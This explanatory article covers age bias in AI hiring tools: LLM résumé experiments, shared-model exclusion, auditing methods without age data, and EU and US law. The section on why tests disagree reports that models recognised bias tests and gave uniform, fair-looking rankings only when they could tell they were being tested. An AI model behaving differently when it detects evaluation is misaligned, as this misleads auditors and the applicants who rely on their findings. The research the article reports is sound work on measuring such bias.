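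For some of the models, post-training may instead have exposed an age preference that was already there. Before post-training, Granite 4's choices hardly depended on whether a candidate's skills fitted the job. A model that chooses nearly at random will show little or no age gap whatever it has learned, so Granite 4's gap of zero is weak evidence that it had no age preference. Post-training may then have made its choices depend on the profiles, including the dates. This explanation fits Olmo less well, because its choices already depended on skills before post-training.

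Bone and colleagues also asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10. Post-training again moved the ratings against older candidates, but by only 0.075 of a point. Nobody would notice a shift that small in a single score, but it could decide who gets the last interview slot when many applicants have nearly equal scores.

The experiment had no candidates over 58, though human employers in the American field experiment were least likely to call applicants aged about 65. It also had none aged 36 to 44, so although the paper calls its older group "over 40", the results don't cover people who have just gained ADEA protection.

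The short profiles contain no work history, so older candidates get no credit for experience. A model might also score a 55-year-old lower for having the same job title as a 28-year-old. A full résumé would show the office manager's 36 years of work, which might offset part of the gap or make her age more obvious.

Finally, the models had to be small enough to run on a single graphics chip, which ruled out the leading commercial ones. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested two older commercial models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch on yes-or-no decisions about people. When the request stated the person's age, both models were more likely to output yes for 25- and 45-year-olds than for 65-year-olds, and the preference was strongest for 25-year-olds.

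### When the same person loses everywhere

Suppose 100 older people each apply to the same ten employers, and age bias causes 100 of the 1,000 applications to be rejected. If one prejudiced employer rejects all 100 people, each of them still has nine chances. But if all ten employers use the same biased model, it may reject the same ten people every time, leaving them with no chances.

The number of unfair rejections is the same, but the harm to the unlucky ten is much greater. That harm is also harder to spot, because an auditor would find that each employer sharing the model turned away one in ten older applicants, whereas the prejudiced employer turned away all of them.

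Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If the models had decided by coin toss, they would have excluded about 1% of candidates (11 chances in 1,024). The raw models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

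Most of this agreement comes from post-trained models being better at judging which candidate suits the job, not from bias. A badly qualified candidate should expect to lose everywhere. But the older and younger versions had identical qualifications, so better judgment cannot explain the 5.6-point difference between them, which means that roughly one older candidate in 18 lost almost everywhere because of a graduation year.

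*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that an employer who uses a second model to check the first would catch fewer mistakes than expected, because different models tend to make the same errors.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from software that does not read résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as attitude to risk and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like a group of at least 50 of the employer's current staff.

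Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. On average it recommended rejecting 42% of applications, and if ten decisions were made independently at that rate, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. Positions differ in how selective they are, which makes the gap smaller, but the researchers accounted for this and still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce. They ran the same analysis on a large field experiment that sent invented applications to 108 big American companies, and those employers' decisions looked independent.

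The reason is probably that an applicant can play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics uses the stored results for each new application. One poor performance can therefore affect a person's later applications that use pymetrics for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues report results by race but not by age. Age could well matter, since reactions tend to slow as people get older and the models learn from current staff, who may be young. Nobody has published the figures by age.

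*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. He learned that the firms all used the same algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition. For an older applicant, the signal could be a date she cannot change, such as her graduation year.

There are reasons to think total exclusion will be rare. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant would have passed at least 52. Those rejected everywhere they applied would have passed other models, but they would have needed about 25 applications, rather than ten, to make rejection from every job very unlikely. Employers who use language models also write their own instructions and choose different models, and a person may look at the results. In real life, the applicants in Bone's experiment would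 not always have faced the same rival.

These objections reduce the danger but do not remove it. An applicant who must send 25 applications to get the chances that others get from ten is still worse off, especially if they can only work near home. An individual employer can do little about this because it sees only its own decisions. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run the same tests on many firms' systems to see whether the biases coincide. They also suggest that firms fine-tune models on their own examples, which seems realistic for a large bank but not for a shop with one vacancy.

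### Results that favour older applicants

Another well-known study seems to show ChatGPT preferring older people. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) began with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men across these sources, although US census figures show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. On IMDb, where the researchers knew the celebrities' real ages, the women were on average 6.5 years younger.

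Such pictures can influence what people believe. The researchers asked 459 Americans to search Google for images. Some searched for occupations and then guessed the average age of people in each one. Those who had picked an image of a woman guessed an average age about 5.5 years lower than those who had picked an image of a man for the same occupation.

In 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, using the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it only a name and an occupation for each. The male and female names were similar in popularity and in the age they suggested, but on average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with degrees 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

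They then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, while young women scored above young men. The effect of age was small. After allowing for occupation and name, an extra 30 years added a little over one point.

These scores may simply reward experience. ChatGPT made up both the ages and the careers, and an older applicant would usually have had a longer career. The scores therefore do not show that ChatGPT would prefer a 58-year-old to an equally qualified 30-year-old. Bone and colleagues kept the qualifications fixed and changed the year, which is much closer to the comparison that matters in discrimination law. A model could reward 30 years of experience and also mark someone down for graduating in 1990.

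In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), to agree or disagree with the statement "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and with the same statement with "younger" and "older" swapped. Each model answered each version 30 times in each of 12 languages. The researchers combined the answers into a score from −2 to +2, where a negative number meant a preference for older workers.

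Nine models scored below zero, from −0.09 to −0.77. The tenth scored +0.07, too close to zero to count as a preference. The abstract says that all ten favoured older workers, but the results table does not support this. Of the six workplace topics in the study, age produced the weakest preference.

This mild preference is mostly a difference in how strongly the models rejected the two statements. GPT-5.2 scored −1.47 on the first, firmly rejecting the claim that younger workers are better, and +0.91 on the swapped statement. The paper describes such positive scores as support for older workers, but under its own scoring rule they mean that the model disagreed that older workers are better. Only this reading produces the published average of −0.28. Eight of the ten models, on balance, rejected both statements, and most of those eight rejected the one favouring younger workers more strongly.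 Only Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick clearly agreed that older workers were the better choice.

Most of the models gave the sensible answer that, in effect, age should not decide the matter, but that answer does not predict how they would evaluate two résumés.

### Older women and older men

At Barcelona's public job agency, people aged 46 to 55, the oldest in its records, were the most likely to make a shortlist, and those aged 16 to 25, the youngest, were the least likely. But Galdón-Clavell found that the oldest group's advantage went mainly to men. The agency shortlisted 13.3% of men aged 46 to 55 and 10.4% of women of that age, a female-to-male ratio of 0.77.

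Women were shortlisted at a lower rate than men in every age group, but the gap did not grow steadily with age. The ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 0.94 at ages 16 to 25, 0.87 at 26 to 35 and 0.93 at 36 to 45. Something seems to change after 45, but the cause is unclear because the records include no data on skills or experience. The older women may have had shorter careers, perhaps because they had raised children. The agency's staff may also have searched differently for men and women, since the software let them filter by sex as well as age.

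Women of 50 were missing from the shortlists, but auditing age and sex separately would not have revealed this. Such audits would have shown only that the agency favoured people over 45 and that women made up about half of those registered and half of those hired.

Bone and colleagues also looked at age and gender together in language models, and found that older women faced about the same age penalty as older men. The penalty was significantly larger for women in only two of the ten models, by one or two points. The post-trained models tended to prefer women's names slightly. By contrast, field experiments with human employers found clearer evidence of discrimination against older women.

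It also differs from the ChatGPT résumé scores, in which men gained more from age. ChatGPT gave women less experience when it wrote those résumés, so men may have gained more because the older women's résumés were weaker. A model that both writes and scores résumés can introduce bias in the writing even if its scoring is accurate.

In real hiring, an applicant supplies her own dates, so she would notice if ChatGPT shortened her work history by 0.9 years. It might still describe her experience more modestly if she asked it to draft her résumé, but the study did not test this.

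### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question, particularly whether the model can tell it is taking a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied this with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied race and sex through names but did not vary age, though their findings about tests probably apply to age as well.

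In one test, models ranked four applications that were identical except for the names, and gave all four the same rank every time. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers asked afterwards what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also varied in quality, which made the names less conspicuous, the models offered that explanation only 2% of the time.

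A statement about whether organisations should hire younger or older workers is just as obviously a test. The model's response probably shows what the developer taught it to say about age, which matters to a manager who asks a chatbot for advice on hiring policy. A choice between two people with different skills, with a graduation year at the end of a line, looks much more like ordinary work, so it may reveal a preference that the model would deny if asked.

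This explanation must be incomplete, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favored younger candidates more strongly when the request explicitly mentioned age. Newer models may be more cautious, but nobody has directly compared old and new models on age.

The way a test collects answers can also produce bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that models asked to choose between résumés without a "no preference" option may default to patterns such as favouring a particular position in the list. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first on a list of four moved a candidate up by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or sex.

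Bone and colleagues swapped the order of the candidates to control for the effect of position. The model still had to choose one, so a very slight preference could decide the outcome. The ratings from 1 to 10, which shifted by less than a tenth of a point, better show how slight the preference was. But the forced choice is fairly realistic, because an employer with one interview slot left also has to choose.

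The same model can also look fair or unfair depending on which of its answers researchers examine. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. On average the models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the men, but the jobs they suggested for men were only slightly more managerial. An age test that looks only at interview choices could miss bias in a model that recommends a 58-year-old but suggests paying her less, or that describes her as reliable and a younger applicant as a leader.

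Test results also go out of date as models change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released over three years and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between the older and newer ones. GPT-4o mini's treatment of résumés in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the models employers use in late 2026. The same caution applies to the ten open-weight models, although they all leaned the same way, which makes a sudden reversal on age less likely.

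A real hiring process involves factors that tests of a model leave out. In Barcelona, staff read each vacancy, chose the search terms and drew up the shortlists, while search software handled the other steps. The preference for people aged 46 to 55 could reflect experience, the type of vacancy or the staff's judgment. It also describes only people who made it into the records. If the agency or its software had already removed the older applicants with the weakest prospects, those who remained would look unusually successful.

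The most obvious gap in the evidence is for the leading commercial models. Researchers have asked GPT-5.2 for its opinion of older workers and tested how GPT-5.6 Terra judges applicants with different names, but there seems to be no large published test in which either model was asked to choose between a 1990 graduate and a 2015 graduate with the same skills. Such a test would not be hard to run, because Bone and colleagues have released their code and all their prompts, and their final run took about 24 hours on one chip. A researcher could send the same prompts to a commercial model, add candidates in their sixties, and include a version with full work histories to see whether experience makes up for an earlier graduation date.

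## Detecting age bias when age was never recorded

Tests with invented résumés show how a model might treat older applicants, but an auditor needs to know real applicants' ages to find out how an employer's software has treated them. Many employers prefer not to ask, which is reasonable because a recruiter who can see a birth date can use it to reject people. But if an employer never records ages, neither the employer nor a rejected applicant's lawyer can count how many older people the software turned down. Workday has used the absence of age data as an argument in the lawsuit over its screening tools. At iTutorGroup, the alleged rejection rule needed birth dates, and the EEOC probably needed the same dates to count the 200 or more people it rejected.

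### What an auditor calculates

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for office jobs and the software selects 182 of them for interview. For once, the employer knows everyone's age.

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 40 to 49 | 300 | 72 | 24% |
| 50 or over | 300 | 30 | 10% |

The selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. An auditor who uses the ADEA's cutoff of age 40 combines the last two rows, which gives 102 selected out of 600, or 17%. The impact ratio, the older group's rate divided by the younger group's, is 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85, above the usual warning level of 0.80.

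The auditor also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. A significance test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would normally produce:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/applicants A + 1/applicants B)]

Here p is the selection rate of both groups together, 18.2%. Dividing the gap of 0.03 by 0.025 gives a z of 1.2. If age made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 23% of the time. Researchers normally look for a figure below 5%, which requires a z of about 2. On both measures, the employer appears to have no problem.

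If the auditor draws the line at 50 instead, the result is completely different.

| Comparison | Rates | Ratio | How often chance would produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or over with under 40 | 17% and 20% | 0.85 | 23% |
| 50 or over with under 40 | 10% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.03% |
| 50 or over with under 50 | 10% and 21.7% | 0.46 | 0.001% |

The software selects people over 50 at half the rate of people under 40, but it selects people in their forties at such a high rate that grouping them with the over-50s hides the difference. The 58-year-old office manager would be in the over-50 group, which has a one-in-ten chance of being selected.

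An auditor should report both the ratio and the test, as Galdón-Clavell did in Barcelona, because the ratio measures the size of the gap and the test measures only whether chance could explain it. With 100 applicants and the same rates, the over-50s' ratio would still be 0.50, but chance would produce such a gap at least a quarter of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between rates of 20% and 19.5% is statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.975.

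### Which age bands a court will accept

American courts disagree about whether the over-50s in the example could rely on the 0.50. In the leading case, Pittsburgh Glass Works laid off about 100 salaried employees in March 2009. Several who were over 50 sued, arguing that the layoffs had disproportionately affected people their age. The company replied that employees over 40, as a group, had been more likely than younger ones to keep their jobs.

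In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allowed the claim for workers over 50 to go ahead. The judges reasoned that the ADEA forbids discrimination because of age, and that the age of 40 only determines whom it protects. They relied on two Supreme Court decisions. The first, from 1996, held that a dismissed 56-year-old could sue even though his replacement was also 40 or older. The second, a 1982 race case, held that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory test by promoting more of the Black candidates who passed it. The EEOC supported the employees.

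Three other federal appeals courts had ruled the opposite way: the Second Circuit, which covers New York, in 1989, the Sixth in 1991 (in an opinion that does not bind later courts) and the Eighth in 1999. The Second Circuit worried that any plaintiff could set a group's minimum age at their own and find that the group had done badly. The Eighth thought employers would have to equalise results across a nearly infinite number of age groups, which would force them to consider age. So the same 1,000 applicants could support a claim in Philadelphia but probably not in Manhattan, assuming that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA.

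McAllister (2019), in *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases*, writes that subgroup claims have proved most difficult under the ADEA. Plaintiffs still bring such claims. In 2023, for example, John Zeman, whom Twitter had laid off at 63, was suing in the Northern District of California on behalf of former employees aged 50 and over.

The Third Circuit has the stronger legal argument, since a rule that allows only one comparison would protect a 42-year-old better than a 62-year-old. But the worry about picking convenient groups is valid. An auditor who tests five separate age groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 23% chance of at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. The employees' expert in Karlo tested five groups, and when the company's expert lowered the limit to 1%, the results were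 no longer significant. The employees' expert replied that nearly all the groups pointed the same way before the correction. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because groups such as "over 45" and "over 50" contain many of the same people. The appeals court sent this dispute back to the trial judge.

In the example, the over-50s' result would easily remain significant after the correction. An auditor can avoid much of the argument by choosing the age bands before seeing the data. The Third Circuit accepts groups with a lower age limit and no upper one, such as everyone over 50. A group aged 50 to 55 would leave out people over 55, and if the employer had favoured those older people, it would be hard to say that the younger group lost out for being old.

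Instead of using age bands, an auditor can put each person's exact age into a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of selection changes with each year of age. The simplest version assumes a steady trend. In the example, it would spread the over-50s' disadvantage across everyone and miss the advantage of people in their forties, so the auditor should look at selection rates by age first.

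### Asking applicants

The most direct way to learn applicants' ages is to ask them. The employer adds a voluntary question at the end of the application form, and the software saves the answer under a random code, in a file that recruiters cannot open. An auditor later uses the codes to join the answers to the results. This requires an extra page, some access controls and a few seconds of each applicant's time. When the ICO (2024) audited vendors of recruitment software, it found that some guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and told them to ask candidates for accurate information instead.

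The method fails when people do not answer. The NYCLU, a civil liberties organisation in New York, describes an audit based on 10 million applications that left out almost 40 million others because the applicants' race was unknown. Even the Barcelona agency, which dealt with job seekers directly, had no gender recorded for 24% of the people in its records. Older applicants have a reason to skip a question about age, since they cannot check whether the recruiter sees the answer.

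Missing answers reduce the sample, but they distort the result only if the people who answer are selected at a different rate from those who don't. Suppose an employer selects 20% of younger applicants and 30 of 300 applicants over 50, or 10%, so the impact ratio is 0.50. Half of the older applicants answer, and the more confident ones, who also have better résumés, are more willing to. If those 150 include 24 of the 30 selected, the selection rate for older applicants appears to be 16%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.80, which no longer looks like a warning sign.

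Asking for a year of birth is better than offering a menu of age bands, because an auditor can regroup years but cannot split bands. The Barcelona audit published results for people aged 36 to 45 and 46 to 55, so a reader cannot use them to calculate a ratio at 40 or 50.

### Matching applicants to other records

An auditor who has applicants' names and addresses can also look up their year of birth in many American states' voter registers. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked North Carolina voter records to car insurance prices to study race. Matching takes specialist work, and the employer has to look up personal information that applicants chose not to give. It also misses people who never registered or have moved, and it can confuse two people with the same name.

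The employer has birth dates for the people it hired because payroll requires them, but calculating selection rates by age also requires the ages of the people it rejected. Auditors sometimes compare hires with the local workforce instead, which costs almost nothing but assumes that the applicants resembled that workforce. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) describes a Dutch audit of student grants that had the same problem, because public statistics by postcode described the whole population and students with grants probably differed from it.

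Even accurate neighbourhood figures can leave the selection rates of older and younger applicants very uncertain. Suppose 100 applicants come from one area, 30 of them are over 50, and the software selects 15 people, but the auditor doesn't know which applicants are over 50. If all 15 were over 50, the older group's selection rate was 50% and the younger group's was zero. If none were, the older group's rate was zero and the younger group's was 21%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that without very strong assumptions, an auditor generally cannot calculate a gap between groups from this kind of indirect information. Data from more areas helps only if the applicants in some of them are almost all old or almost all young.

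### Estimating age from graduation year

Estimating age from graduation year is the easiest method because the year is usually already in the file. But some estimates will be wrong, and those errors change the result.

The simplest case is random error. Suppose the estimate puts 20% of the 400 applicants under 40 in the older group and 20% of the 300 over 50 in the younger group. The "younger" group then consists of 320 younger people and 60 older ones, and its selection rate falls from 20% to 18.4%. The "older" group consists of 240 older people and 80 younger ones, and its rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

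| Share of each group misplaced | "Younger" rate | "Older" rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 19.2% | 11.3% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 18.4% | 12.5% | 0.68 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 1.00 |

At 40%, the estimate is still better than a coin toss, but the employer passes the four-fifths rule. The shrinkage follows a formula:

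measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

With 20% of people placed in the wrong age group, 84% of the "younger" group really are younger and 75% of the "older" group really are older, so a true gap of 10 points between the groups appears as 5.9 points. Xin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for race and point out that it applies to other protected traits.

If the employer asks a random sample of applicants for their real ages, an auditor can work out a and b and use the formula in reverse, dividing the measured gap of 5.9 points by 0.59 to get the true gap of 10 points. Without such a sample, *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) advises trusting an estimated gap only if the age estimates are good and the true gap is small. That advice is awkward for an auditor looking for large gaps. But if the errors are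 random, the true gap is larger than the measured one, so the method is safer for finding bias than for ruling it out.

Nearly all errors in graduation-year estimates, however, make people look younger, so the "older" group contains few younger people. If 60 of the 300 older applicants are classified as younger and no younger applicants are classified as older, the ratio is 0.53, much closer to the truth than 0.68.

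The other effect can make the gap look too big. Suppose the software scores recent degrees higher, so the 60 older people who have them pass at 20%. The other 240 pass at 7.5%, which still makes 30 selected out of 300. The auditor counts the 60 as younger and reports a ratio of 7.5 ÷ 20 = 0.375, when the true figure is 0.50. Xin and colleagues likewise found that errors connected with the outcome could inflate a gap as well as shrink it. In this case, the auditor has in effect measured how the software treats people who look old on paper, which is useful to know but is not the same as how it treats older people.

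*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) proposes counting people by probability instead of assigning each to one group. If someone with a 2008 degree has a 30% chance of being over 50, they count as 0.3 of an older applicant and 0.7 of a younger one. The auditor no longer has to choose a cut-off, but Xin and colleagues note that it can also overstate or understate the gap.

The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *AI in recruitment* that the ICO found developers inferring candidates' race, age and gender to monitor for bias. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* also describes tools that search for candidates who might make a workforce more diverse, based partly on their predicted age. A recruiter could use the same prediction to avoid older candidates, so an employer should keep age estimates made for an audit away from recruiters, just as it would birth dates.

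### Sending paired applications

A correspondence study run on the employer's own software can test for age bias without using anyone's real age. Suppose the tester sends 200 pairs of applications that match except for graduation year, with a 1990 degree on one and a 2015 degree on the other. In 170 pairs, both versions get the same result. In the other 30, the software selects only the younger version 21 times and only the older version 9 times. If age made no difference, those 30 should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

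Writing matched résumés by hand is expensive, and an employer would have to repeat the test whenever the software changes. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the staffing company ManpowerGroup tried to automate the test. They used language models to write 100 basic résumés and then versions that add one clue about a trait such as age, sex or disability. A matching program ranks them against five job descriptions. Some of the basic résumés fit the jobs and others do not, so the test can detect whether a clue moves a good candidate down the list or a poor one up.

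Most measures stayed within tolerance, including the share of people who kept their place on the shortlist. Two others gave borderline warnings, one of them for the neutral résumés, which had no added clue. With 90 checks, an auditor should expect four or five false alarms at the 5% level, so the method corrects for the number of checks. It also reports each result against both a strict research threshold and a looser one meant for executives and lawyers, so anyone reading that a system "passed" should ask which threshold it met.

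If a language model writes the résumés, it may make the older version slightly weaker without the tester noticing. Yashwant and colleagues reduce this risk by writing the qualifications first and adding the age clue separately. If a language model also scores the résumés, they recommend using one from a different company. The software may recognise that it is being tested, as Vohra and Ravikiran found when several applications were identical except for the names. To check that a test can find bias, they added known disparities to some of the results. The test detected the large disparities well but did not reliably detect the smallest. An auditor could do the same for age by deducting half a point from every applicant with a degree from before 2000.

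The most serious limitation is that a paired test can miss disparate impact entirely. The firm described earlier used a model that relied on a software certificate, which half of its younger applicants held but only a fifth of the older ones. Two applications with the same certificate but different ages would always get the same score, so the firm would pass the test even though its impact ratio with real applicants was 0.40.

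### What European law allows

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not include age in its ban on using sensitive data, although European employers sometimes worry that data protection law forbids them to collect such information for an audit. Article 9 in principle bans the use of "special categories" of data, which cover a person's race or ethnicity, politics, beliefs, union membership, health, sexuality and genes, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Van Bekkum explains that EU equality law protects six traits, all of which are special categories except age and gender.

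The GDPR's ordinary rules therefore allow an employer in the EU to ask for a year of birth to test for age bias. The employer needs a legal basis and a clear purpose, and should collect no more data than the audit requires.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act let vendors of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, use special categories of data to find and correct bias. It therefore added little for an audit of age alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced it on 27 July 2026 with Article 4a, which gives the same permission to employers that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI.

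Article 4a of the EU AI Act matters when an auditor wants to combine age with another trait, for example to see whether the software rejects older disabled applicants. Disability data are special-category data, and the article allows their use only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It also forbids access by "other parties", which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. The employer or vendor must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects applicants' privacy but could leave a rejected applicant without evidence later.

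The AI Act's more useful provision for age is Article 10(2), which requires checking training data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, this requirement takes effect for hiring systems on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, though those used by public authorities have a later deadline. Article 4a does not require employers to look for bias.

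### Audits that include age

Most public audits of hiring software come from New York City, whose audit law covers only race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out. Galdón-Clavell cites a review that found 116 such audits. None had to include age, so an employer could publish a perfect result while its software rejected everyone over 50. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which describes software for these audits, lists the range of groups covered as one issue other cities should consider.

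Vendors do more bias monitoring in private than they disclose. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that most vendors the ICO audited monitored their tools for bias, and that the weaknesses in this monitoring concerned traits other than gender, ethnicity and age. But one vendor had never formally assessed its tool's accuracy and relied on it being "at least better than random".

Published audits with figures on age are rare. The paired test by Yashwant and colleagues includes age but uses invented candidates, while Galdón-Clavell's Barcelona audit uses real ones. In the Barcelona audit, age groups differed less in who was hired than in who was shortlisted, so an audit of final results alone would have understated the differences.

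The agency's records included nobody aged 55 or over, which Galdón-Clavell noticed only by comparing them with the city's labour force. An impact ratio could not have revealed the gap, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

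## What rejected applicants can claim, and from whom

A rejected applicant who wants compensation usually has to sue, even if an audit shows that the employer's software passes over people in their fifties. Her main federal claim in the United States is under the ADEA, which covers employers with at least 20 employees. She must first file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or within 300 days in states with their own age-discrimination agency. She can sue 60 days after filing, even if the EEOC has done nothing. If she wins, she can recover lost pay, doubled if the employer broke the law wilfully, but not damages for distress.

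A graduation-year filter is a good test of the ADEA because it falls between an explicit age limit and an ordinary job requirement. In the recruiter's search described earlier, a cut-off of 2012 kept 140 of 300 profiles and dropped the 58-year-old office manager, who graduated in 1990.

### When a graduation year counts as age

The office manager could claim disparate treatment, meaning that the employer rejected her because of her age. The Supreme Court made this claim harder to win in Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009). Jack Gross was 54 when his employer, an insurance company, moved him to a new post and gave many of his old duties to a colleague in her early forties. By five votes to four, the Court held that a worker must prove that age was the "but-for" cause of the decision, meaning that the employer would have decided differently without it. Under Title VII, it can be enough to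 prove that race or sex was one motive among several.

Age need not be the only cause of the rejection. A manager might reject the 58-year-old both for her age and because she lacks a bookkeeping qualification. Her age made the difference if he would have interviewed a 30-year-old without the qualification. If he would have rejected the 30-year-old too, she loses, even if he plainly thought her too old.

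A filter makes part of this proof easy, since the software dropped her because of the year 1990 and would have kept the same profile with 2015. The employer can still argue that she would probably have heard nothing anyway, because the recruiter wrote to only 10 of the 140 people who remained. That argument would weaken any claim for lost pay.

The harder problem is that the recruiter filtered by graduation year, not age. In Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), a company fired Walter Biggins, aged 62, a few weeks before his pension rights would have become permanent after ten years' service. The Supreme Court held unanimously that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not, by itself, age discrimination. A 35-year-old can have ten years' service, so an employer can act on length of service without considering age. The ADEA is aimed at employers who assume that older people are less able,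 and an employer can fire someone to save money on a pension without assuming that.

An employer could defend the graduation-year filter in the same way. The filter would have kept a 58-year-old who listed only a master's degree from 2016, and it dropped 37-year-olds who finished college in 2011. But the Court left room for a claim against an employer that uses pension status as a stand-in for age because it assumes that people with pensions are old. Graduation year tracks age much more closely than length of service does. The applicant would still need evidence of the recruiter's intent, such as a message asking for someone young, or a cut-off year that nobody can explain any other way.

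The EEOC's regulations on application forms and job advertisements can help a rejected applicant, but neither covers a silent filter. Asking for a birth date on an application form does not in itself violate the ADEA. However, because the question may deter older people, the EEOC will examine such forms closely to check that the employer has a lawful purpose. The agency is stricter about advertisements. It lists "recent college graduate", along with "young" and "age 25 to 35", among the phrases that violate the Act unless an exception applies. An advertisement for recent graduates therefore gives a rejected applicant written evidence, but an employer can get much the same list of candidates without creating that evidence by omitting the phrase and setting a graduation-year filter to 2012.

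### The filter's effect, whatever the motive

If she cannot prove a motive, she may be able to claim disparate impact. Suppose the search included 120 people aged 40 or over and 180 younger people. The filter kept 20 of the older group (17%) and 120 of the younger group (67%), an impact ratio of 0.25. A gap of that size in a group of 300 is far too large to attribute to chance, and she can identify the specific practice that caused it, as the law requires.

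The Supreme Court first allowed disparate-impact claims under the ADEA in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005). The city, in Mississippi, had given proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, and most officers over 40 had served longer. The officers still lost, because the ADEA lets an employer rely on a "reasonable factor other than age", and the Court accepted that the city needed to match starting pay in nearby forces. That defense is easier to meet than the one under Title VII, where an employer has to show that the practice was necessary to the business and can still lose if a less discriminatory method would have worked as well.

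The employer, though, has to prove the reason. Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (2008) concerned a laboratory that laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of them aged 40 or over, after managers had scored staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills. The Supreme Court held that the employer must both produce evidence for its defence and persuade the court, so the workers do not have to disprove it.

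The recruiter's employer would have to explain why it chose 2012. If it says it wanted current software skills, the office manager can reply that it could have tested for them. The EEOC's regulation on the defence lists as relevant how closely the factor relates to the employer's stated purpose, whether the employer checked its effect on older workers, and whether it took steps to reduce the harm. An employer that set the filter with little thought will struggle on all three. A firm hiring next summer's graduates for a training scheme has a better case. The EEOC's position is that an employer cannot use this defence if the court decides that the year was really an age limit.

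### Whether a job applicant can make that claim

The police officers in Jackson and the laboratory's staff were already employees. Federal courts disagree about whether job applicants can also claim disparate impact under the ADEA. Two important cases on the question involved cut-offs much like a graduation-year filter.

Richard Villarreal was 49 when he applied for a sales job at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 2007. Reynolds had instructed the firms that screened applications to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. It hired 1,024 people for the job in about three years, and 19 of them were over 40. In 2016 the full Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled that Villarreal could not claim disparate impact. Dale Kleber, a lawyer, was 58 when he applied to the medical company CareFusion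 for a post that asked for three to seven years' experience and no more. The company hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 the full Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected Kleber's disparate-impact claim by eight votes to four, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

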